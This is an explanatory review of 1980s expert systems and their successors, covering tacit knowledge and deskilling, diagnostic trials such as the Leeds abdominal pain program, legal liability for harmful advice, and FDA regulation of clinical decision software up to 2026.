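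Sociologists questioned whether expert systems contained the specialist's skill, as both the people who feared them and the people who sold them often assumed. Bloomfield (1988), in *Expert systems and human knowledge*, argued that the sociology of science could help people understand and design expert systems, because both fields were concerned with the nature of knowledge.

The best-known objection came from the British sociologist Harry Collins. In the 1970s he had studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that written instructions were not enough. The scientists who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already knew how to build one. In the 1980s Collins applied this finding to expert systems, arguing that specialists can state only part of what they know, so the system's rules contain only that part, and the user supplies the rest without noticing.

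MYCIN's burn rule, for example, applied to patients with "serious" burns. A doctor who has treated burns can decide whether they are serious and type the answer in a second. The program then appears to have done all the work, although it depended on a judgement it could not make.

The American anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who began observing knowledge engineers in artificial intelligence laboratories in the late 1980s, reached a similar conclusion. The engineers tended to think of knowledge as something a specialist could put into words in an interview. They paid less attention to what specialists did from habit or had picked up from colleagues, and they seldom watched specialists do their ordinary jobs. Forsythe argued that much knowledge was missing from the rules because the engineers had not looked for it.

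If Collins and Forsythe were right, skilled people still had to use some of their skill when working with an expert system, so they were unlikely to lose all of it. But giving the same program to novices, who were often the users its sellers had in mind, would be risky. A novice may not know what counts as a serious burn, or when an instruction has stopped making sense. In the experiment by Roth, Bennett and Woods, technicians who only gathered the data the program requested followed it further in the wrong direction than the others did.

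Testing a program with specialists would not reveal this problem, because they would fill the gaps themselves. A program might even perform well for ten years and then get worse, though its rules had not changed, because experienced users had retired and their successors could not fill the gaps.

The argument does not show how large the missing part is, and its size must vary from task to task. PUFF took its data from instruments, so it needed little judgement from anyone until the specialist checked the report. The help system in DELTA, the locomotive repair program, may have supplied some of what a beginner lacked.

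### The test station program that could not teach

Supporters of expert systems answered the worry about newcomers by arguing that a program containing a specialist's knowledge could also teach it. The United States Air Force tried this with the Maintainer's Associate, which it had demonstrated in the field in 1985. The program helped technicians repair a test station, a large set of equipment for checking electronic units from the F-111 aircraft.

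*Maintainer's Associate Training Instructional Environment* (Jones, Bamford and colleagues, 1989) described a plan to turn this job aid into a tutor. The job aid told technicians where to take a measurement and asked for the result, whereas the tutor would ask trainees where they wanted to measure and then give them the result.

The plan did not work. The original developers had worked with specialists to decide the best order of tests and had stored it as a fixed tree. The program could find the next test in the tree, but it had no record of why that test was a good choice. Where two tests were equally useful, the developers had picked one arbitrarily, so a tutor based on the tree would have marked a trainee wrong for choosing the other. Trainees would have learned the tree without learning how to find a fault. Jones and colleagues knew that MYCIN's rules had caused similar trouble in the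 teaching program GUIDON, but they had expected their design to avoid the problem.

They replaced the rules with a model of how the parts of the test station were connected. The new tutor used the model to rate every possible measurement by how far it would narrow the search. Suppose that ten parts are under suspicion. A measurement at one point will clear three of them if the signal is good and seven if it is bad. The tutor multiplies each number by the total failure rate of the parts that would remain under suspicion, which represents how likely that result is. If the failure rates add up to 5 for the seven parts and 3 for the other three, and the measurement costs 2 units of time or money, the rating is:

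(3 × 5 + 7 × 3) ÷ 2 = 18

The tutor scored a trainee's choice of measurement by comparing its rating with the highest rating, which marked the best measurement to make next.

Jones and colleagues also designed the tutor to hold back help. If a trainee's choice scored below a level set by the instructor, the tutor prompted the trainee for a better one. It offered an explanation after a second poor choice and a recommendation after a third. Trainees who were doing well and asked for either got only a message encouraging them to continue without help. A job aid gives everyone the answer immediately, which saves time on the repair but gives a beginner no reason to work it out.

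The new tutor shows that a computer can be set up to make trainees practise, but the project was a demonstration and did not test whether they learned more. The tutor also taught only the logic of the search, not how to find the right wire among hundreds in the real equipment.

The original program's history is better evidence, and it supports the worry about newcomers. According to research that Jones and colleagues cite, experienced technicians recognise familiar faults from their symptoms, but go back to reasoning about how the parts are connected when a fault is new to them. A program that supplies only the shortcuts from symptom to fault may help beginners with common faults but leave them unprepared for rare ones.

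### Abdominal pain in eight hospitals

The strongest evidence that a diagnostic program could improve doctors' work came from British hospitals. A patient with sudden abdominal pain may need an urgent operation for appendicitis or may have nothing serious, and the first doctor to decide is often one of the least experienced. F. T. de Dombal's group at the University of Leeds developed a program to help doctors make this decision.

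This program used Bayes' theorem to compare a new patient's symptoms with the records of 6,000 earlier patients and calculate the probability of each diagnosis. It was not an expert system like MYCIN, because it did not apply specialists' rules, but doctors used it in much the same way, entering their findings and receiving a suggestion they were free to ignore.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a trial at eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. It compared 4,075 patients seen before the system arrived with 12,662 seen while doctors could use it. An initial diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the diagnosis on discharge.

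| | Before the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Errors that delayed necessary surgery or endangered life | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.34), but the other improvements were too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Unnecessary operations also fell by almost half. Because the trial compared two periods, other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. However, the mix of patients was similar, and results improved at each centre with a baseline.

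Besides getting help from the computer, the doctors filled in a structured form that made them ask every patient the same questions, and some got regular reports on how often they had been right. At four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to measure these effects separately. With forms alone, the accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With forms and the computer it reached 64.8%, and with forms, the computer and reports every hospital averaged at least 68%. The forms therefore added 11 percentage points and the computer about eight more. The team's statistical analysis found that the forms and the computer contributed about equally.

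A doctor who fills in a form still has to examine the patient and decide what to write, and may do both more carefully because the form has a space for every finding. The form therefore does not replace the doctor's skill the way a finished diagnosis might. More than half of the improvement in these groups came from the form, which gave doctors more practice in gathering evidence.

Sutton (1989) gave the computer even less credit in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the field. He criticised the trials for poor design, bias and selective reporting, and thought that much of the benefit came from the forms and some from the reports to doctors. His separate study, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989), covered 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right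 in 65%. The program had done better in the English trial, where its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of the cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. That figure excluded patients whose diagnosis the doctor thought obvious.

### After the computer was taken away

Adams and colleagues measured how well doctors did while they had the system, which cannot show whether the doctors' own skill had grown or shrunk. *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975), an earlier study of the same program, came closer to measuring this because it recorded the diagnoses doctors made themselves. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 84% over the first five months of using the system, then moved back towards its earlier level when the researchers stopped giving them the computer's results.

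The doctors were no worse than at the start, so the study does not support the idea that they had lost skill, though five months was a short time in which to lose a skill acquired over years. They also did not keep what they had gained. The computer seems to have helped more by checking their work than by teaching them, and people may become less careful when the checking stops.

The de Dombal group later tested whether a computer could teach doctors instead of advising them on each patient (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*). They compared ways of supporting inexperienced staff at two English hospitals, with 12,506 patients in all. Doctors who had forms and a computer teaching package did at least as well as those who had forms and the computer's advice on each case. This is the best evidence from the period that a computer could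 help newcomers learn. It also suggests that hospitals could have had most of the benefit while doctors still made every diagnosis themselves. But the study compared groups of doctors over set periods and did not follow individuals to see whether they still had the skill years later.

Few doctors used the abdominal pain program for long enough to lose much skill. Seven health districts in north-west England began trying it in 1987. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that only two were still using it routinely after 12 months.

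### Cheaper staff and the evidence from workplaces

Little research addressed whether employers replaced skilled staff. Holden's doctoral thesis, *A Multiple Perspective Approach Towards the Assessment and Development of Expert Systems* (1991), came closer than most because it examined the organisation as well as the program. Holden developed an expert system that handled office computer faults at the help desk of a two-site manufacturing company. He also surveyed other manufacturers that used expert systems.

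At the help desk, Holden analysed the number and difficulty of the calls, how quickly the experts responded, and what the system cost to run and maintain. Such figures can show whether a program saves experts time, but it is hard to tell from them how it affects skill. If staff called the experts less often, they might have learned from the program how to fix their own computers, or they might be following its instructions without understanding them, and the call log would look the same in both cases until the program was unavailable.

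Holden found that few manufacturers had taken up expert systems, mainly because of organisational and personal obstacles rather than technical ones. Enthusiasts often built systems for problems in their own departments without support from senior managers, and could not get them past the prototype stage. Companies could hardly have replaced many skilled workers with programs that never entered regular use. But Holden noted that firms kept their experiences confidential and that most of what was known came from suppliers, so some cases may have gone unreported.

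Jones and colleagues wrote that relying too heavily on older automatic test equipment, at the expense of trained staff, had already caused problems when the equipment detected fewer faults than expected and there were too few technicians to make up the difference. They described a radar for the Hawk missile whose built-in tests sorted faults into 50 categories, each labelled with a repair, but those repairs corrected fewer than half of the faults. Neither example involved an expert system, but an employer who dismissed specialists because a rule-based program could diagnose the common faults would have run the same risk.

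The military also had other reasons to use fewer specialists. Equipment was becoming more varied and there were fewer recruits, so the Air Force wanted technicians with general skills who could look up the details. A fall in the number of specialists would not by itself have shown that a program had displaced them.

### A measurement from 2025

A direct test of whether skilled people get out of practice came much later and involved a different kind of program. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use artificial intelligence to mark suspicious areas on the live video.

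*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in some of their colonoscopies at the end of 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

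Testing whether people lose skill through lack of practice requires measuring their unaided work before and after they start using a system, and the studies of the 1980s did not do this over a long enough period. A colonoscopy study did compare doctors' unaided examinations before and after a program was introduced, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so those examined without the program in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors were also busier, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later three months, including those with the program, 74% more than before. The study does not show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice, or how the program affects beginners.

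The program also took over a different part of the job. It searches for adenomas while the doctor is searching, so the doctor can come to depend on it to notice them. MYCIN and the abdominal pain program needed a doctor to examine the patient and enter the findings first, so their users kept practising examination even if they became worse at reasoning from the findings to a diagnosis.

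## Who was legally liable when advice caused harm?

No court in the 1980s seems to have ruled on an injury caused by a medical or industrial expert system. Lawyers, writing mostly in American law reviews, tried to predict how a court would rule by looking at cases about broken needles, aviation charts and business software.

An invented case makes their arguments easier to compare. A software company is building a system that recommends drug doses. Its knowledge engineer interviews a specialist, who explains that patients whose kidneys work at less than 50% of normal should get half the usual dose of a certain drug, because their bodies remove it slowly. The engineer writes this rule:

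> If kidney function is below 30% of normal, halve the dose.

A company sells an expert system, and a hospital installs it. A physician there enters the details of a patient whose kidneys work at 40% of normal. The system recommends 400 mg when the right dose is 200 mg. The physician prescribes the recommended dose, and the patient goes deaf.

George Cole, a California lawyer, answered a question on a computer mailing list about harm caused by an expert system's advice. In his reply, *Expert System Liability* (1987), he predicted that the injured person's lawyer would sue everybody involved, because the law did not clearly settle who was liable.

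### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence claim was one of the two main ways a patient could seek compensation. The patient had to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard the law expected and so caused the injury. A company that had tested its program with reasonable care would have a defence even if the program was wrong.

Strict product liability applies even if the seller took care. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a seller is liable if a product was unreasonably dangerous because of a defect when sold, reached the user without substantial change and injured someone.

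One reason for this rule is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over its customers. If a company sells 1,000 copies of a program and expects to pay $500,000 a year for injuries, it can charge $500 more a year for each copy. A company that builds a program for one hospital would have to charge that hospital the whole $500,000.

Courts applied strict liability to products but not to services, so lawyers spent much of the decade arguing over whether an expert system was a product or a service.

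### The physician and the hospital

A claim against the physician would be for negligence, because American courts had generally refused to hold doctors and dentists strictly liable for faulty products they used in treatment. *Computer-Aided Medicine* (Mortimer, 1989) describes a New Jersey case, Magrine v. Krasnica, in which a dentist's needle snapped in a patient's jaw. The judge reasoned that the dentist had no better chance than the patient of discovering the defect, and that the patient had come to him for his professional skill. The judge concluded that the manufacturer should bear the liability.

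The question would therefore be whether the physician acted reasonably in accepting 400 mg. In a 1981 article that Mortimer draws on, Brannigan and Dayhoff compared medical programs with navigational charts. A professional can rely on a chart's data but still has to judge what to do with them. Similarly, a physician could rely on a program to flag certain test results, but had to watch for an unusual susceptibility in the patient that would not trigger a warning.

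In the invented case, much would depend on how widely doctors knew the 50% limit. If every drug handbook gave it, a jury might well find the physician careless. If few people except specialists knew it, the physician would have a better defence, since the hospital had bought the system to supply such knowledge. The patient could also challenge the choice of system. Mortimer thought a jury might find a physician negligent for buying a new system without checking what other doctors thought of it.

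Mortimer also suggested that if the system had no defect, the only reasonable conclusion was that the physician had been negligent. This goes too far, because a careful doctor with a sound program can still choose a treatment that fails. The specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions often disagreed about the right treatment.

Courts had also mostly refused to hold hospitals strictly liable for medical products. But a hospital that employed the physician would normally have to pay for the physician's negligence. It could also be negligent itself, for example if the company had sent out a disk correcting the 30% figure and nobody at the hospital had installed it. Mortimer saw no reason to treat a hospital that made its own expert system differently from any other manufacturer.

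### Was an expert system a product?

The patient's best chance of using strict liability was against the company. Mortimer compared expert systems with both products and services. A disk is a physical object, but it is worth little without the ideas recorded on it. A company can correct a program after making it, as it can repair a machine, whereas a service no longer exists once performed. But the physician or hospital owns the program, and the patient never touches it. Gill, in a 1986 article that Mortimer quotes, thought one of the more persuasive arguments for calling an expert system a service was that it practises medicine, but still placed such systems in a grey area between the two.

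Mortimer gave most weight to how the customer obtained the program, and borrowed a comparison with buying a suit. A program written for one hospital counts as a service, like a tailored suit, while one sold unchanged to many customers counts as a product, like a suit off the rack. Frank (1988), in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two*, similarly thought that the contract to develop an expert system was clearly a service, because the developers had to immerse themselves in the customer's field, but that later sales of the finished program might involve a product.

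On this view, the deaf patient's rights would depend on a contract they had never seen. The patient would have to prove negligence if the company had written the system for this hospital alone, but might not have to if it had sold the same program to 500 hospitals, even though the rule and the injury were the same.

Frank reported that no court had yet decided in an injury case whether software was a product or a service. Courts had considered the question in contract disputes, because the main American law on sales covers goods but not services. In Micro-Managers v. Gregory (1988), a petroleum company paid $59,828 for custom software that malfunctioned. Labour and support made up $55,968 of this, or about 94%, so the court treated the contract as one for services. Levy and Bell (1990) described the case in *Software Product Liability* and pointed out that courts had not approached strict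 liability in the same way.

Some commentators thought cases about published information might show how courts would treat expert systems. In Saloomey v. Jeppesen (1983), a navigational chart wrongly showed that an airport had a full instrument landing system, and a fatal crash followed. The court held that the charts were products because the publisher mass-produced them and pilots were likely to rely on them without changing them. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), another court held a publisher strictly liable for a faulty landing procedure even though the information had come from the government. But in Cardozo v. True (1977), a Florida court refused to treat a recipe as a product after an exotic ingredient poisoned a woman who had bought the cookbook.

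The patient's lawyer would compare the dosing program to the charts, since the company had sold identical copies and physicians used its figures unchanged. The company's lawyer would compare it to the cookbook. Brocklesby could be especially useful to the patient because it suggested that a company could be strictly liable even if the mistake came from the specialist.

### What the patient had to prove

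A patient claiming negligence might have to find one mistake among thousands of pieces of information in a program, and then show that someone had failed to take reasonable care over it. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Mortimer doubted that this would help, because errors occur in complex programs even when programmers are careful.

The source of an error may have been easier to find in an expert system than in other software, because a program like MYCIN could display the rules behind a conclusion. The patient's expert witness might find the 30% figure in a few minutes. Proving that the engineer had been careless would take more evidence, such as notes of the interview and records of how the company had tested the rule.

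Calling the system a product would not have removed all these difficulties, because American law distinguished between two kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, and a design defect if the design itself is unsafe. Mortimer wanted strict liability for manufacturing defects and negligence for design defects.

| | Negligence | Manufacturing defect | Design defect |
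|---|---|---|---|
| **What the patient must show** | Someone's carelessness caused the injury | The program departed from its design and caused the injury | A safer design was reasonably available |
| **Possible evidence** | The engineer never checked the rule with the specialist | The company's written design gives 50%, but the program contains 30% | A check against a standard drug handbook would have been practical |
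| **Does reasonable care protect the company?** | Yes | No | Often, because the test resembles negligence |

This distinction was easier to apply to needles than to expert systems. If the company's written design gave 50% and a typist entered 30%, the program had a manufacturing defect. If the specialist had mistakenly said 30% and the program matched its design, the design was defective. In the invented case, the engineer changed the figure while turning an interview into a rule, which could count as either designing the program or producing it. Brannigan and Dayhoff had noticed that these two stages were hard to separate in software.

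Mortimer's proposal might therefore have helped fewer patients than it seemed to. Many of expert systems' mistakes came from faults in their knowledge. A missing rule, a common fault in Digital's R1, would almost always be a design fault, and so would MYCIN's failure to recommend fluids for cholera.

### Arguments over the company's liability

Brannigan and Dayhoff went further than Mortimer and suggested treating every program used for patient-related functions as a product automatically subject to strict liability, which would discourage companies from releasing programs that still had defects. Mortimer replied that delay could also do harm if society badly needed the programs. She accepted that a company knew more than its customers about the risks and could buy insurance, but she said insurance might be unavailable or too expensive. Strict liability could then drive out small companies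 and leave the market to large ones that could pay for injuries themselves.

Levy and Bell, who practised law in Palo Alto and wrote mainly to advise software companies, objected that strict liability might make the developer of a medical program pay when a treatment failed. They expected such a program to rely on clinical judgements and rules of thumb, so its developer could no more eliminate every error than a doctor could guarantee that a treatment would work. The objection applies to most expert systems, but it is weaker for the kidney rule, because the specialist had stated the correct limit and the company had got it wrong.

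Cannataci (1989), in *Liability for medical expert systems*, suggested that legislators might restrict lawsuits to avoid discouraging people from creating such systems. He also distinguished systems for professionals from those for the public. Mortimer thought home diagnostic programs, which did not yet exist, would be the simplest case for strict liability, because consumers would buy a mass-produced program and use it without a doctor as intermediary.

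A company could also try to protect itself with a warning or disclaimer. The British Medical Association published COMET, a program of more than 100 rules about consent to medical treatment, and anyone could order the disk by post. The program opened with a notice that the user was ultimately responsible for decisions. Mortimer thought the publisher's liability would depend largely on how courts interpreted the notice.

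Disclaimers mainly limited what the customer could claim. A contract might have limited the hospital to a refund, but the patient had not signed it, and Levy and Bell warned that such terms had little or no effect on injured third parties. A warning might work better if it included instructions for safe use. "Do not use for patients with impaired kidneys" could have prevented the overdose, but "this program may contain errors" would not have helped the physician judge the dose.

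### The knowledge engineer and the specialist

The patient could sue the engineer for ordinary negligence, because the specialist had given the right figure and the engineer had recorded a different one. It was less clear whether an engineer could commit malpractice, which meant failing to meet the higher standard courts expected of doctors and lawyers. Courts had been reluctant to apply that standard to programmers, who had no licence or agreed education.

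Levy and Bell found some signs of change. In 1985 the American tax authority considered a program that had produced an incorrect tax return because its programmer had not updated it for a change in the law. The authority treated the programmer as a tax preparer, someone paid to complete other people's returns. In 1986 an Indiana court compared a business that had hired a programmer to a patient seeking medical treatment.

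By the same reasoning, a court could hold the engineer who wrote a dosing rule to the standard of a doctor. This would spare the court from inventing a standard for programmers, but Levy and Bell thought it might be unfair, because programmers usually rely on information from others. An engineer with no medical training might not notice if a specialist gave the wrong limit.

The specialist in the invented case has a good defence. Even if the specialist had said 30%, the patient would have trouble bringing a malpractice claim, because such claims normally required a relationship in which doctor and patient had agreed to treatment. The specialist had only answered an engineer's questions and never met the patient. Cole asked whether the specialists behind such a system knew that the computer would do more than process numbers. But he doubted that the company could fully shield members of licensed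 professions from liability.

Cole looked for guidance in two cases about negligent information. In 1973 a court allowed a claim against a company whose miscalculation had left a school underinsured when it burned down, although the company had no contract with the school district. In 1982 a similar claim against IBM failed because IBM had sold an insurance broker the equipment and software to process the broker's own information. A specialist who supplied a dose limit seems closer to the company that miscalculated. But both cases concerned lost money, so neither settled what someone owed a physically injured patient.

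In *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?*, Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990) warned that knowledge engineers, specialists and users could all face legal scrutiny. They predicted that courts might come to see expert systems as systems of knowledge and experience rather than as passive software.

### The professional in between

Frank thought the physician would protect the company from most claims. Only licensed doctors could practise medicine, so a physician who blamed a program for a wrong treatment would be admitting to letting it act as a doctor. In his view, a profession that excluded outsiders had to accept complete responsibility for its mistakes in return. A court could then find that the physician's decision had broken the chain of causation between the program's error and the injury.

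If the deaf patient won $500,000 from the physician, the physician might sue the company to recover it. Frank pointed out that the physician would have lost only money, and courts generally limited strict liability to physical injury and property damage. The physician would therefore have to prove first that the program was defective and then that the company had been negligent. A wrong answer might not prove a defect, since courts expect a doctor's diagnosis to be reasonable, not always correct. The company might win if it had tested the program carefully and stated its limits, but Frank expected courts to demand more care over programs that had no model of causes behind their rules, which included most medical systems of the time.

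Mortimer accepted that one could argue that the physician's judgement broke the chain of causation, but she thought patients should still be able to recover damages from a manufacturer that had sold a defective program, because they were the people it was meant to benefit. Hyman, in *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems*, also saw the division of responsibility between the manufacturer and the person acting on the advice as a key issue.

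Frank's argument is most convincing if the physician could realistically have caught the error. The physician could have looked up the drug in a handbook, but could not have examined hundreds of the system's rules during a consultation. Experiments have since shown that even experienced people often accept wrong advice from a computer. Making the physician legally liable for the whole loss would have reinforced the double bind Woods described, in which users had responsibility without control over the reasoning. It would also have given the company less reason to look for the mistake, even though the company could correct it for every hospital at once.

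The argument was weaker in industry when no person reviewed the output. Frank expected makers of computer-aided manufacturing systems to face more liability as their software took over more of the process. By this reasoning, the maker of a cement kiln controller that adjusted the fuel directly would have had less protection than Westinghouse, whose GenAID system advised an operator.

An industrial customer's loss was often purely financial. A power station that stopped a healthy generator on bad advice would have to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier, and such contracts could severely limit compensation. In one case that Levy and Bell describe, a business claimed $186,000 for lost customers and other costs after its computer system proved defective. Its contract allowed only repair or replacement of the faulty parts, and the court upheld that restriction.

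### Liability for ignoring a good system

Some lawyers thought that a physician could also be negligent for not consulting a program, for example if it contained the correct 50% limit but the physician prescribed 400 mg from memory and the patient went deaf. *Removing Some Impediments to Development of America's Third- and Fourth-Generation Health Care*, an article in the *American Journal of Law & Medicine*, listed both failure to adopt medical computers and computer malfunction as legal risks.

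The best-known precedent came from shipping. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after their captains, who had no working radios, missed the weather forecast. Most tug companies did not yet supply radios, but the court still held the owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. Petras and Scarpelli applied the case to medicine in a 1975 article, *Computers, Medical Malpractice, and the Ghost of The T. J. Hooper*. By their reasoning, a physician could not escape liability just by showing that few other doctors used computers.

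Averill (1984), in *Computers in the Courtroom*, expected that courts might require physicians to consult diagnostic computers once the computers were ready for clinical use. She proposed that if a patient was harmed after a physician had consulted one, the court should admit the computer's diagnosis as expert opinion. This would encourage physicians to use the computers, because agreement with the program would help their defence. The patient could challenge the program's reliability, and the jury would decide how much weight to give its diagnosis.

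Averill's proposal needed a change in the rules of evidence. Frank explained that a computer's output normally counted as hearsay, meaning evidence from a source that lawyers could not question in court. There were exceptions for routine business records, but it was much more doubtful that a diagnosis would qualify. The jury would be free to reject the program's opinion, partly to stop physicians from relying on it too heavily as a defence.

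Mortimer thought physicians could conceivably be liable for not relying on a system that was more reliable than human judgement. She argued more firmly that a physician would be negligent for failing to use the national computer network that matched donated organs with patients. Federal law required hospitals with transplant centres to join this network to receive payments from public health insurance. However, the network was not an expert system, and no law required doctors to consult an expert system.

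Diagnostic programs of the 1980s were not much like the tugboat's radio, which was cheap and gave captains forecasts they could understand. INTERNIST-I's developers said it was not reliable enough for clinical use, and doctors outside Stanford had no practical way to consult MYCIN. The abdominal pain program from Leeds was a better candidate, but a hospital could have argued that the program's structured forms alone, which produced about half of the benefit, were enough.

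The patient would also have to prove that consulting the program would probably have prevented the injury. In Friedman's study of Iliad and QMR, consultations produced a net gain in correct diagnoses equal to only about a tenth of the cases that doctors and students had first missed. An average benefit that small would not show that a consultation would probably have helped a particular patient. The dosing case would be easier to prove, because the patient's expert could enter the same facts into the program and show that it recommended 200 mg.

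To judge by Teach and Shortliffe's survey, a duty to consult would also have been unpopular with doctors.

### What courts had decided, then and since

According to Levy and Bell, by 1990 courts had decided few software product liability cases of any kind and had been reluctant to apply strict liability to software. Their closest examples involved a radiation machine that had killed patients, a truck whose computer-controlled brakes had failed, and a spreadsheet that a construction company blamed for a bid that was too low. None of these programs was an expert system. *Knowledge Based and Expert Systems*, an article on safety and law, predicted that lawsuits over defective expert systems were inevitable.

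Expert systems may have injured people despite the lack of judgments, since a privately settled case would have left no precedent.

American courts have continued to reject almost all malpractice claims against software developers, according to *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018). By 2025, it was still unsettled in the United States whether software is a product. That May, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This was an early trial court ruling about a chatbot that consumers used directly, so it did not settle how liability works when a program advises a physician instead of the patient.

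The European Union's 1985 Product Liability Directive did not mention software, but its 2024 directive expressly counts software as a product. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

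## How did regulators and professional bodies respond?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence about a medical device before it is sold, whereas courts consider a harmful product after it has injured someone. At an FDA workshop on computer-aided diagnosis, an agency official explained that the legal definition of a device was broad enough to include computer programs (FDA, 1996). In September 1987 the agency published a draft policy on which programs it would check before sale. The draft would have exempted most medical expert systems, because a qualified person could review their advice before it affected a patient.

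### Competent human intervention

Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, listed four kinds of software whose makers would not have had to register with the FDA or notify it before sale:

- general-purpose products, such as a spreadsheet
- programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice
- programs for teaching and non-clinical research
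- programs that provided an opportunity for competent human intervention

A company whose program did not allow such intervention would have had to notify the FDA. Programs that fitted none of the draft's categories would have needed premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review.

The fourth exemption mattered most for expert systems. According to *Genetic database software as medical devices*, the FDA applied it to systems meant to involve competent human intervention "before any impact on human health occurs", such as a clinician using judgement and experience to check the output. Under this wording, MYCIN, INTERNIST-I and ONCOCIN would probably all have been exempt if a company had sold them, because a doctor made the final decision. A program that measured a patient's blood pressure and adjusted a drug pump by itself would not have been exempt.

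The test was harder to apply to a monitoring system such as VM, which raised alarms about patients on ventilators. A nurse could check an alarm before changing anything, but had nothing to check if VM failed to raise one.

An opportunity to intervene could also be of little use if the doctor had only ten seconds to decide or could not find out why the program recommended a drug. The word "competent" raised a further problem, because the doctors who most needed a program's specialist advice were often the least able to judge it.

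### A draft that lasted 18 years

The FDA repeated the policy in a second draft in 1989 and used it for years without finalizing it. At the 1996 workshop, Harvey Rudolph of the FDA said that the agency had no software policy, only a "draft". He said that applying every device rule to all medical software would place a tremendous burden on the agency and the medical community. The FDA therefore wanted to exempt programs that posed little risk.

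Rudolph proposed judging that risk by the seriousness of the disease, how soon the user needed the information, and how clear the program's method was. He also wanted to consider whether the advice agreed with accepted practice, how the program presented it, and whether it concerned an individual patient. These criteria covered much that the 1987 test had left out. Rudolph said in *Roadblocks on the Medical Superhighway?*, from the trade magazine MD+DI, that a policy might follow fairly quickly after another public meeting planned for that September.

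No general policy followed. In its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998), the FDA scaled its review of medical software to the severity of the injury a fault could cause, including indirect injuries, such as when wrong information led a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. But the guidance dealt with what companies should submit for review, so it did not replace the exemption for expert systems.

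The FDA withdrew the draft policy in 2005. It later explained, in *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), that medical software had become much more common, varied and complex since 1989, and that the draft did not adequately cover all of it. The agency did not say that doctors had been failing to catch programs' mistakes. Lawyers writing in the BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report thought the withdrawal left companies somewhat unsure when the FDA would regulate their software.

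### The four conditions in the 2016 law

Congress revived the idea of professional review in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed some software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the part of the law about software that advises health professionals. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions it interprets are law. The FDA does not regulate such software as a device if it meets all of them:

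1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
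4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

A program could pass the 1987 test if a doctor was free to reject its advice. The fourth condition also requires that the doctor be able to find out what the advice is based on. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language who should use the program, for which patients, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the program point out missing or unexpected data about the patient.

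One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor has enough time to consider its suggestions. But the doctor cannot tell which facts from the patient's record the program used or which most affected its suggestions. The FDA would regulate this program as a device, even though the doctor can reject every suggestion.

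Soon after the 2016 law, the FDA considered a stricter reading. According to *Genetic database software as medical devices*, the FDA wrote in draft guidance that users should be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. A program that met this standard could save doctors time or remind them of things they knew, but it could not stand in for an absent specialist, which was MYCIN's original purpose. The 2026 guidance requires only that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation, which is easier for a specialist program to satisfy.

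A program that fails one of the other conditions can be regulated even if a person reviews its output carefully. PUFF took its data from instruments that measured a patient's breathing. If the FDA counted these data as signals, PUFF would fail the first condition even though a specialist checked every report. The law also keeps some blood transfusion software under regulation, which might include programs like the one Guerlain and her colleagues tested in blood banks.

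### Urgent decisions and over-reliance

The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go unregulated, but the FDA intends to regulate one that uses the same facts to predict a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

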